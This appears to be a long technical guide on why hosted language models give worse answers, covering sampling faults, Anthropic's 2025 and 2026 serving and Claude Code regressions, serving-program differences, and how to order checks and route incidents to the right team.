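Sampling picks one of these tokens. The server divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, so a low temperature makes likely tokens more likely. At zero, the server always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.99, "approved" and "declined" add up to only 98%, so top-p sampling also keeps "pending" and discards the rest.

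The server computes probabilities and samples again for each new token, then converts the tokens into text. The lender's program may process that text further, for example by extracting a tool call, before the applicant sees anything.

If a sampling fault removes "approved" from the three remaining tokens, "declined" has an 84% chance of being chosen (8 out of 9.5), and the assistant will probably give the applicant the wrong news. The model computed the right probabilities, so an investigator can't find this fault by inspecting its weights and needs a record of each step.

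| Step | Example of a fault | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Short requests go to servers set up for very long ones | The server and server type for each request |
| Prompt assembly | A program discards the model's earlier reasoning | The full text that reaches the model |
| Token probabilities | A speed optimisation makes out-of-place tokens likely | Log-probabilities of the chosen tokens |
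| Sampling | A fast search misses the likeliest token | Temperature, top-k, top-p and any penalties |
| Returned text | The next program cannot read a malformed tool call | The raw tokens before conversion |

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through the company's API or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. At first the company could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, but by late August they had become frequent enough for it to open an investigation. It found three faults that overlapped in time.

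| | Misrouting | Corrupted output | Approximate top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Where | Own API, Bedrock and Vertex AI | Own API | Own API |
| Symptom | Worse answers in general | Stray foreign characters, syntax errors in code | The likeliest token sometimes missing |
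| First action | Fix on September 4 | Rollback on September 2 | Rollback on September 4 |

The misrouting sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic does not explain why those servers answered short requests less well.

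These percentages understate how many people encountered the fault. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Coding sessions involve many requests, and even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once if each request were routed independently. But routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. As a result, some users got bad answers repeatedly while others had no trouble.

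Sticky routing also makes a fault harder to reproduce. An engineer who copies a user's prompt into a new conversation will probably reach a healthy server and get a good answer. To reproduce the failure, the engineer has to send the prompt to the server the user reached, which requires a log of where each request went.

The fault in the routing logic was already more than three weeks old when the load-balancing change of August 29 increased the share of misrouted requests. Complaints jumped that day, so anyone searching a list of recent changes would mistake the load-balancing change for the original cause. Reversing it would probably have cut the misrouted share back towards 0.8%, which would have mitigated the problem without fixing the routing logic.

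The corrupted output came from a configuration error on the company's own TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting mid-reply. Unlike in the loan example, the server was sampling from probabilities that were already wrong.

Anthropic's first public notice covered only part of the problem. Willison's blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a statement that new serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, from August 25 to 28, and that the company had rolled it back for that model. The dates match the corrupted output, so this was probably the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 went on producing corrupted text for about five more days. An engineer who confirms a fault in one model should check every other model that received the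 same release.

### How rounding can remove the likeliest token

The fault in top-k selection had a longer history, which involves two number formats, bf16 and fp32. Bf16 uses 16 bits and keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the numbers it can store are 1/512 apart, while those in fp32, which uses 32 bits, are only about 0.00000003 apart.

Suppose the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.4005 and "accepted" a probability of 0.4001.

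| Token | Value in fp32 | Value in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| "approved" | About 0.4005 | 0.400390625 |
| "accepted" | About 0.4001 | 0.400390625 |

An operation that works in fp32 ranks "approved" first. In bf16, "approved" and "accepted" tie, and an operation may pick "accepted" because it comes first in the vocabulary. Either choice would be harmless if every part of the program made the same one.

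Claude computed token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processor works natively in fp32, so the compiler converted some operations to fp32 to make them faster. Anthropic found that, as a result, operations that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed, and that token could be excluded altogether. In a simplified example, one step computes the highest probability in fp32 as 0.4005. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it uses probabilities rounded to bf16. The rounded value, 0.400390625, is less than 0.4005, so neither "approved" nor "accepted" qualifies, and the program has to choose a less likely token.

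Engineers noticed in December 2024 that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround without knowing the cause. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision. They rewrote the sampling code to correct the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

Removing the December workaround exposed another fault. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate version of top-k. Each model is spread over tens of chips or more, so an exact search means sorting numbers held on different chips. The approximate search may make mistakes among the least likely of the k tokens, which hardly affects the answers. But a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, such as leaving out the most likely token. This happened only with certain batch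 sizes and model configurations.

The engineers had correctly diagnosed and repaired one fault, but some answers got worse. A team in that position could easily conclude that its diagnosis was wrong and restore the old code, which would bring back the precision mismatch and hide the compiler bug again. It is safer to switch a workaround off in a test copy before removing it, and to look for the original symptom over a wide range of batch sizes and models.

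It is unclear how many models the compiler bug affected. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there too.

### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases them to a small group of users or servers, known as a canary. None of this caught the faults in time. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the model writes a wrong line of code, runs it, sees an error and corrects the line, a benchmark that scores the finished program will give it full marks, even though a user would have waited longer and seen the mistake.

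Average scores are also poor at detecting a fault in 0.8% of requests because, as with one bad server in a hundred, the fault barely changes them. A test for a specific symptom needs much less data. If stray Thai or Chinese characters appear in one English answer in 1,000, and almost never in a healthy system, then 3,000 answers give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Nobody has to know the right answers to run this test. After the incident, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

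Anthropic does not describe what its canary releases showed, but there is reason to expect them to miss faults like these. A small group of servers may never run the batch sizes that trigger a compiler bug. Testing on that group also can't reveal the effect of a later load-balancing change that shifts traffic across the whole system, and the misrouting became serious only after such a change, 24 days after it began.

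Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can see users' conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers could not simply open the bad answers and look for a pattern. Logging the server type, software version and settings for each request can give a company some of the diagnostic benefit of weaker privacy rules without anyone reading conversations.

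The faults overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose because each produced different symptoms on different platforms. The dated notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) show how the diagnosis changed. The September 9 notice listed two faults, both supposedly resolved, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. On September 12, the company found that one of them had also affected Opus 3. The full account of September 17 described three faults, including the corrupted output. Someone who checked their own findings against the September 9 notice would have had an incomplete list of faults and affected models.

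### Differences between serving programs

Companies that run open models on their own machines must choose a serving program, and that choice alone can change the answers. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in five such programs and in a reference program, transformers. They kept the weights, sampling settings and type of GPU fixed, applied each model's chat template themselves and sent one request at a time. The biggest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B got 78.47% right in transformers and 61.87% in Ollama.

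Two hidden defaults explain most of this. One was that Ollama added a special token that many models expect at the start of the text, even though the researchers had already prepared the prompt and set an option meant to keep it unchanged. Removing the added token raised accuracy by 7.35 percentage points for the DeepSeek model and 8.34 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. It usually works by dividing the positive logit of any token already in the text by 1.1. If the correct number has already appeared and has a logit of 10, the penalty lowers it to 9.09, and the model instead writes an unused number with a logit of 9.5. This seriously harms performance in mathematics, where each line of working repeats numbers from the line before. Setting the penalty to 1.0, which switches it off, raised the DeepSeek model's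 accuracy by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67.

For Llama, the two corrections add up to 10 points, about equal to its whole gap from the reference. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19 points, more than its gap of 16.6, so their effects probably overlap.

Removing the start token is not always the right fix. When Gu and colleagues investigated a drop in Gemma 3's accuracy on the same mathematics problems in vLLM, they found that the start token was missing. The investigator has to check whether the model was trained with a start token and count how many it receives now.

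Other differences come from the arithmetic and can raise or lower a model's score. Prefix caching stores the server's work on the beginning of a prompt so that later requests can reuse it. The caching splits the calculation into pieces and changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. On GPQA, a test of 198 science questions, turning prefix caching off gave the DeepSeek model seven more right answers in Ollama and one fewer in llama.cpp. Another program, LMDeploy, chose arbitrarily between tokens whose rounded logits were equal. When Pape and colleagues made it follow the reference program's rule, the same model gave seven fewer right answers.

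Matching the reference can therefore lower a score without introducing a fault. Pape and colleagues also looked for a single layer that caused the remaining differences and found none. Small rounding differences built up through the network until a different token ranked first. The prompt tokens and sampling settings are worth aligning first, since mistakes there can lower a score by many points and are easy to correct. Any remaining gap of a few questions may be due only to rounding.

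This experiment deliberately excluded some sources of variation in a live service, such as changing batch sizes. Gu and colleagues examined 70 resolved errors from two serving programs. The largest group, 30.6%, came from the serving program's own logic, such as how it schedules work. Faults in low-level routines for the chips made up 24.5%, and pure rounding problems 19.4%. Like other counts of reported bugs, these figures leave out faults that nobody recognised.

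### Faults in the program that calls the model

The three overlapping changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, mentioned earlier, led to about six weeks of complaints. This time, Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API and serving system were unaffected. The faults were in Claude Code and two related products, which prepare requests and send them to the model. A customer who sent the same task straight to the API, with their own instructions, would have avoided all three faults.

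One change that users complained about worked as designed. Claude models have a setting called effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. In February, Claude Code used high effort by default, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks at medium effort, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a menu to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It later restored high effort as the default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

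The setting did what its designers intended, so an engineer looking for a broken component would not have found one. Deciding how much accuracy to give up for speed requires knowing what users want, so that decision belongs to whoever manages the product. The internal tests measured the loss of accuracy correctly but couldn't show how much it would bother people.

The March 26 change contained an ordinary programming bug. Anthropic stores its work on the beginning of a conversation in a prompt cache so that the next request costs less, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity to make room. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation left idle for an hour. The server then has to process all of it again, which uses up a significant part of the user's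 allowance. Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning once, when the user came back.

The bug made the program do this on every turn. Suppose a session has ten blocks of reasoning when the user returns:

| Request after the break | Earlier reasoning it should have included | Earlier reasoning it included |
|---|---|---|
| First | Block 10 | Block 10 |
| Second | Blocks 10 and 11 | Block 11 |
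| Third | Blocks 10, 11 and 12 | Block 12 |

Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. If someone sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program discarded even the reasoning for the current task.

The same bug probably also explains complaints that usage allowances were running out too fast. A prompt cache works only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same. Each time the program removed a block, the text changed, so the server had to process much of the conversation again. A company that sends complaints about quality and usage to different teams could easily investigate this bug as two separate faults.

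The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it depended on how Claude Code's handling of conversations, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together. Even with complaints coming in, engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it.

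Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automatic code reviewer to test whether a model could have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code repositories. Opus 4.6 did not find it. The result supports giving reviewers, human or automatic, the code on both sides of a boundary between systems. It is weak evidence of how well the models find bugs, because it concerns one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic does not report the number of attempts or false alarms. Opus 4.7 was also released on April 16, six days after the fix.

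The third change was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Combined with other changes to the prompt, it made the model worse at coding. In later, broader tests, Anthropic found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Limiting text can affect more than style because a model that works step by step may do part of its work in that text.

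Outsiders also found some evidence. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Measuring behaviour this way can reveal a change before anyone has a benchmark for it, but it can't show whether the change came from the model, the settings or the tasks people gave it.

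A Reddit user reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and built a workaround that improved the answers. InfoQ goes too far in taking this improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, because the workaround targeted five different habits and there was no controlled comparison. Reading the prompt that the released program sends would show whether the instructions were still there.

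Other Reddit users pointed out that Claude Code sends some tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than people expect, and that only detailed logs show this. A user who blames Opus for a bad answer may therefore be looking at another model's output, though this routing was not one of the three faults. The log should record which model handled each part of a task.

### Reports from later in 2026

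OpenAI has since had similar trouble. Its Codex team acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 over 48 hours in May 2026, according to Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. A fuller account followed in September, after complaints about a newer model, Astra. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) summarises an update from Tibo, who leads the product and had also described the 2025 investigation. The team found three problems, which were in different parts of the request's path:

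| Problem | Effect | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Skills written for earlier models | They triggered too often, or kept the model from checking its own work | Not given |
| An optional experiment in managing context | The model stopped too early or replied to old messages | Roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users |
| Wrongly configured engines | Measurably worse answers | A small part of traffic |

The engines resemble Anthropic's 2025 faults, and the context experiment resembles the bug that discarded reasoning. OpenAI removed the engines and switched off the experiment. Tibo expected a noticeable improvement, but the summary includes no before-and-after measurements, so readers can't tell how much each problem mattered.

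The fault in the skills is different because nobody had changed them. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. A skill that helped an older model may be unnecessary or harmful for a newer one that follows instructions differently. An investigator who checks only recently edited prompts will miss this. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their skill descriptions, task prompts and AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for agents, to keep unnecessary text out of the model's context. The lender should retest its prompts whenever it switches models, even if the prompts are years old.

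Providers' notices may help little during an incident. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October 27, listed three affected parts of the API. Eight minutes after it appeared, it did not give the cause, the symptoms or the share of requests affected. A customer who sees such a notice knows when to suspect the provider, but still has to find out which of its own answers went wrong.

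### Four checks and the skill behind each

These cases suggest four checks. They work best when the investigator already has a few prompts that fail.

| Check | What to keep the same | What it can find | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send one prompt to every type of server | Prompt, model and sampling settings | Misrouting, bad configurations, faulty chips | Operations: reading routing logs and directing a request to a chosen server |
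| Compare token probabilities with a reference | Every input token | Faults in the serving software, the compiler or number formats | Machine learning and numerical computing: judging how much difference rounding can make |
| Remove prompt lines one at a time | Model, server and test questions | Harmful instructions and outdated skills | Evaluation: choosing tasks that resemble real use |
| Use the public version as a customer would | Nothing beyond the customer's own settings | Bad defaults, lost context, differences from the internal version | Software engineering: capturing the request the program sends |

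The lender's operations engineer should run the first check in two ways. Sending the prompt directly to each type of server shows whether one type gives worse answers. This bypasses the router, so to find out whether short requests are going to the wrong servers, the engineer also has to send requests through the router and record which server handles each one. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, partly to catch errors like the misrouting. The engineer should also repeat the test at busy and quiet times, because some faults depend on batch size, which varies with traffic.

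Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive than comparing answers. If the reference gives "approved" a probability of 0.90 and the live server gives it 0.70, both output "approved" at temperature zero, so their answers match. But their log-probabilities, −0.11 and −0.36, differ by 0.25. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, most serving programs differed from the reference by less than 0.01 on a similar measure, although some models that reason at length varied more. A difference of 0.25 on many tokens would be worth investigating.

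The two servers must receive the same tokens throughout, because once they choose different words, their later probabilities follow different texts and can't be compared. An ML expert can ensure this by feeding one finished answer to both servers and recording the probability each one assigns to every token.

If the probabilities differ, the next step is to compare the results inside the network. Ekka, the tool by Gu and colleagues, automates this comparison. It divides each component's error by the error from rounding. An AI agent matches the components of the two programs, which often have different names and divide the work differently. On 17 real errors, Ekka included the faulty component among its three suspects in 80% of single attempts and cost about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four errors that were still open, and developers confirmed all four diagnoses.

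The method needs a recurring failure and a correct reference. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for defective hardware or faults in how a server coordinates its work. It would also have missed the approximate top-k fault, which arose after the model had computed its probabilities. An engineer can test sampling by giving the same fixed list of probabilities to the live code and to a slow, exact version, then comparing the tokens each keeps. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program of this kind, which gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs.

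Switching off optional features is cruder but quick. Developers did this in more than 60% of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, and in about half they compared the program with another one. If turning off prefix caching consistently restores correct answers, the operations engineer can leave it off as a mitigation, and the ML expert has much less to search.

Testing a 40-line prompt by removing one line at a time takes 41 tests, including one of the full prompt. But two lines may be harmful only together, as may have happened with Anthropic's length limit, and 40 lines form 780 pairs. It takes fewer tests to remove all the recently added lines at once and search for the harmful ones only if the results improve. If the prompt was written for an older model, the lender could start from a very short version and add lines back.

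The choice of test questions matters more than the order of removal, since Anthropic's first tests of its length limit did not reveal the harm. For the lender's assistant, a loan officer should help choose the questions, because an ML expert may not know that applicants often ask why a decision differs from last year's. A 100-word limit might be fine for "Did my loan go through?" but ruin the answer to a question about why the decision changed.

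The last check takes almost no knowledge of machine learning. An engineer installs the version customers have, keeps the default settings and captures the requests the program sends. In April 2026, Claude Code's requests would have shown the medium effort setting and the length limit. They would also have shown the missing reasoning, but only in a session that had been idle for an hour, so the engineer has to recreate the customer's situation as well as use the same version. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the exact public version instead of the one for testing new features.

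The lender can run the last two checks on a hosted model, but not the first. It can compare token probabilities only if the provider returns them. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers include in each response a system fingerprint, which is a code that changes when the serving system changes. They also recommend that customers save the fingerprint with the date, the model's exact name and all the settings. If the assistant starts giving worse answers on the day the fingerprint changes, and the lender hasn't changed its prompts or settings, the lender has good reason to send the complaint to the provider.

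## Assigning the issue to the right people

Each check needs someone with the right access and skills. Assigning the issue to the wrong team adds a transfer hop (a reassignment from one team to another), and the model may keep giving bad answers in the meantime.

### Incidents at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from the company's other cloud services.

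| Measure | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Mean time to mitigation, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People reported so many of the AI incidents partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Users were often the first to notice invalid answers.

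Teams reassigned 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported. One reason is that a monitor names the failing service in the ticket's title, whereas a customer may know only that the system's answers got worse.

The gap is too small to explain much of the delay. People reported 38.3% of AI incidents, and about 11.2% of all AI incidents changed teams. If people had reported only 13.7%, as in other services, about 10.0% would have changed teams. The extra human reports therefore account for roughly one more reassigned incident in 100, while mitigation took 72% longer on average. AI incidents also took longer within every type of mitigation. Better triage would help with the incidents that go to the wrong team, but most of the extra time must have another cause.

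Chen and colleagues classified causes only for severe incidents that had a detailed analysis. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2% of these incidents, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' incorrect use for 14.1% and operators' errors for 12.7%. None of these categories covers bad training data or a poor choice of architecture. Like Google's outage review, the study probably omits models that have become slightly less accurate, so the lender can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own model is at fault.

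*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined a smaller, more recent set of 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the program that runs the model, and about 20% were infrastructure failures. Monitors detected about 74% of the incidents, but the same share involved a general server error, which a monitor can detect without judging whether an answer is good.

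### Whom to call first

Suppose the lender estimates a probability of 0.5 that the fault behind its falling approvals is in operations, 0.3 that it is in the data and 0.2 that it is in the model. The operations engineer needs one hour to check, the data engineer four and the ML expert 24.

| Part | Probability of a fault | Hours to check | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
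| Data | 0.3 | 4 | 0.075 |
| Model | 0.2 | 24 | 0.008 |

If the lender calls them in this order, the operations engineer always spends an hour. The data engineer spends four hours in the half of cases where the operations engineer finds nothing, and the ML expert spends 24 hours in the fifth where neither finds the fault. The average total time is 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 7.8 hours. In the reverse order, it is 24 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 27.7 hours.

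The rule is to start with the check that has the highest probability of success per hour. Suppose two consecutive checks, A and B, have probabilities p(A) and p(B) of finding the fault and take t(A) and t(B) hours. Doing A first saves p(A) × t(B) hours on average, because B is unnecessary if A finds the fault. Doing B first saves p(B) × t(A) hours on average. The first saving is larger when p(A)/t(A) is greater than p(B)/t(B).

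*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) gives this rule for devices such as printers, and *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the same order. The repair cost doesn't affect the order, because the lender pays it whichever check comes first.

With these times, the ML expert should go first only if a model fault is more than 24 times as likely as an operations fault and more than six times as likely as a data fault. If the lender can load the old model in an hour to test whether the new one is at fault, it should run this isolation test second. The average time to find the right part falls to 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.7 hours, although the ML expert still has to find the fault within the model.

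The calculation assumes that there is exactly one fault, that each check is conclusive, and that the cost of a check doesn't depend on earlier checks. In practice, checks can miss faults. If the operations check misses one operations fault in five, a clean result still leaves about a 17% chance that the fault is in operations. The operations engineer should therefore record what the check covered, and the lender should be ready to check operations again.

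The lender should base its probabilities on the confirmed locations of its own past faults and adjust them for the current evidence, because published outage counts and issue trackers leave out many faults. Estimating a probability as 0.5 when it is really 0.4 won't change the order here, because the costs differ so much.

### When to call everyone at once

If all three specialists start together and stop when one of them finds the fault, the average wait is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 6.5 hours. That is only 1.3 hours less than calling them in order, and the total working time rises from 7.8 hours to 10.

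Handovers make a bigger difference. If a ticket waits eight hours each time it changes teams, handovers add an average of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 hours when people are called in order, bringing the total to 13.4 hours. Calling everyone at once then cuts the wait by about half.

The lender should therefore call all three when the fault does serious harm every hour and no mitigation is available, or when tickets wait a long time between teams. It should also call them when each team has found nothing wrong with its own part, because the fault may lie in how two parts work together, such as a new model that is sensitive to the rounding on new servers.

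### Three ways to organise the response

A company can have one general on-call team, a separate rota for each speciality, or a joint squad with someone from each.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General on-call team | One engineer takes every issue and follows written guides | The first check starts at once, with no choice of team | The engineer may not recognise a silent fault in the data or model |
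| Specialist rotas | Triage sends the issue to the data, ML or operations engineer on duty | The person who receives it can investigate in depth | A wrong guess costs a transfer hop |
| Joint squad | All three investigate together | They can test faults that cross boundaries | It takes people away from other work |

General on-call teams become less practical as a company grows. Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle system* says that with hundreds of services, it is nearly impossible for one person to know every area. Specialist rotas are hard to staff in a small firm. A lender with one data engineer, for example, can't have a data rota unless that person is always on call.

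For a small lender, a mixed arrangement makes sense. A general on-call engineer records what was running, does the one-hour operations check and replays last week's applications. The result determines which specialist to call. If that specialist finds nothing, or if the harm is serious from the start, the lender forms a squad. OpenAI used a dedicated squad in its 2025 Codex investigation but published no comparison with another arrangement, so the case doesn't show that a squad was faster.

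Chen and colleagues found that engineers mitigated incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide. The guides may not be the reason, since teams are more likely to write them for familiar problems.

### The yarn shop

The talk *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) follows an incident at a fictional online yarn shop that uses machine learning to rank search results and recommend products. The incident is based on a real outage, fictionalized to hide who was involved.

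An ML engineer named Gabi receives two reports. The support team says customers have complained for several days about "weird" search results. The finance team says revenue is down but can't yet tell where. Neither report comes from a monitor, and nobody knows whether they have the same cause.

Gabi talks to support, finance, the engineers who build the models, the site reliability engineers and the retail managers. The model has trained on recent data, and its configuration hasn't changed. The serving system shows no errors or training–serving skew. A broken model, an outdated model and a serving fault are therefore all unlikely.

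Gabi and a colleague, Imani, then compare 100,000 customer searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. Customers have started looking for lighter yarn because the weather is warm, but the shop's best supplier of light yarn has almost none left. The model can't recommend products that are out of stock, so it recommends odd alternatives that customers don't buy, and revenue falls.

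None of the three specialists has a faulty component to repair. The ML engineer can show that the searches have changed, but someone who manages stock knows what the shop can sell. O'Reilly's *Incident Response* gives a general reason for such cases: machine-learning systems are closely tied to real-world events and users' behaviour. For the lender, the equivalent might be a large local employer closing, which a loan officer could know about before any engineer.

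Gabi and Imani also made a mistake by looking at customers' searches without careful anonymisation, because search text can be private. Underwood recommends that engineers have no access to user data by default. In an emergency, they can get access, but the system logs it and privacy experts review it afterwards. At other times, the experts review each request first.

The lender has to make these arrangements before an incident. Microsoft points out in its guidance on AI incidents that short retention periods and minimal logs also limit what investigators can find out. If the lender deletes the features it computed for each applicant after a day, emergency permission will not bring them back. The lender could instead keep them under an application number, separately from names, and let the on-call data engineer open them with a logged request.

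### How staff divide responsibility

Interview studies show that the boundaries between teams vary. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) describes a project in which software engineers obtained sensitive legal data from the customer and deployed the finished model, while data scientists analysed the data, built the model and measured its performance. The software engineers knew little about the model, and each group lost track of what the other was doing. If the model in such a project started to give bad answers, neither group could easily tell whether the other had changed something.

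Some people do nearly all of this work themselves. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine learning engineers whose work ran from preparing data to monitoring live models. According to *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier report on the interviews, the researchers deliberately recruited people responsible for developing, retraining, monitoring and deploying models. The study therefore doesn't show how common such broad roles are.

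Some duties overlap. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) lists continuous monitoring of a model's performance as a duty of DevOps engineers, who release and run software. In the focus groups by Leest and colleagues, it was mainly ML teams who did this monitoring. If each team thinks the other is watching, nobody may respond to a drop in accuracy.

Even experienced staff can't always tell which team should handle a problem. In the talk *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) lists the "fuzzy demarcation" between Google's reliability and modelling teams as a challenge. The teams had to decide whether poor model quality came from the infrastructure or from the model or data.

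Habits also influence who checks first. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), six interviewed developers said that data problems were the most common cause of model bugs. Two said they check data quality before they inspect the model. This agrees with the order in the example as long as the data check is quick. It is weaker support for calling the data engineer before operations, because the interviewees build models and were comparing the data with the model.

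### Automatic assignment

Programs can assign tickets by learning from old ones. A simple program gives more weight to words that appear often in a ticket but rarely in others. It then finds the past tickets with the most similar weights and suggests the team that resolved them. A ticket containing "join" and "null columns" will probably resemble earlier ones that went to the data engineer.

Newer systems use language models, which can recognise that two tickets describe the same problem in different words. Yu, Fang and colleagues, in *Triangle*, describe one that Microsoft helped develop:

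1. One agent rewrites the ticket in the company's own technical terms and picks out the key phrases.
2. A second agent makes a shortlist of teams, based on similar past incidents and documents that describe each team's work.
3. An agent for each team on the shortlist searches that team's logs and adds what it finds to the ticket.
4. The team agents vote. If one team gets a majority, it receives the ticket, and if not, the process starts again with a new shortlist.

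Yu and colleagues report accuracy of up to 97% and up to 91% less time before the right team starts work. In offline tests, accuracy reached 91.7% at the fifth hop, but this figure doesn't measure how often the first team chosen was the right one. Their study of more than 3,000 teams found that triage time rose steeply with the number of hops between teams.

By January 2025, six Azure teams were using a simpler version, in which each team's agent accepts or rejects incoming tickets. Microsoft reports 90% accuracy and says that one team's time to mitigation fell by 38%. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many tickets were in the wrong queue. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 90.7% of monitor-reported incidents already went to the right team. At that rate, an agent that accepted every ticket would be about as accurate.

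Choosing an individual is much harder than choosing a team. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to name the developer who should fix a bug in two large open-source projects, Eclipse JDT and Mozilla.

| System and task | Correct first choice | Correct answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
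| Triangle, public bug reports | 63.2% | Not given |
| Kiashemshaki and colleagues, Eclipse JDT developers | 15.6% | 47.5% |
| Kiashemshaki and colleagues, Mozilla developers | 1.3% | 75.3% |

For Mozilla, picking one of the ten suggested names at random would have been right about 7.5% of the time, more often than the model's first choice. The researchers split the reports at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from reports filed after those in the test. The model would probably do worse on new reports as people join and leave.

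Large projects often assign a bug to a component first and to a developer later, according to *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers. The lender should do the same and let each team choose who takes the ticket.

### Whether it works for machine-learning issues

These systems work best when the text of a ticket indicates where the fault is, but complaints about a model often describe only a symptom. If operations, data and model faults all lead to the complaint "approvals have fallen", a program that reads only the complaint can't tell them apart. With the lender's probabilities, its best strategy is to choose operations every time, which will be right half the time. A better language model can't improve on this without more information.

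*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest real test, using incidents on Microsoft Azure machines that run AI workloads. About half of the incidents were GPU faults. The paper uses the older incidents to build a database of past cases and a tree of possible causes, and tests the systems on the latest 208. A language model given the incident description and similar past incidents identified the cause with 48.1% accuracy, while a reasoning model given only the description reached 62.0%.

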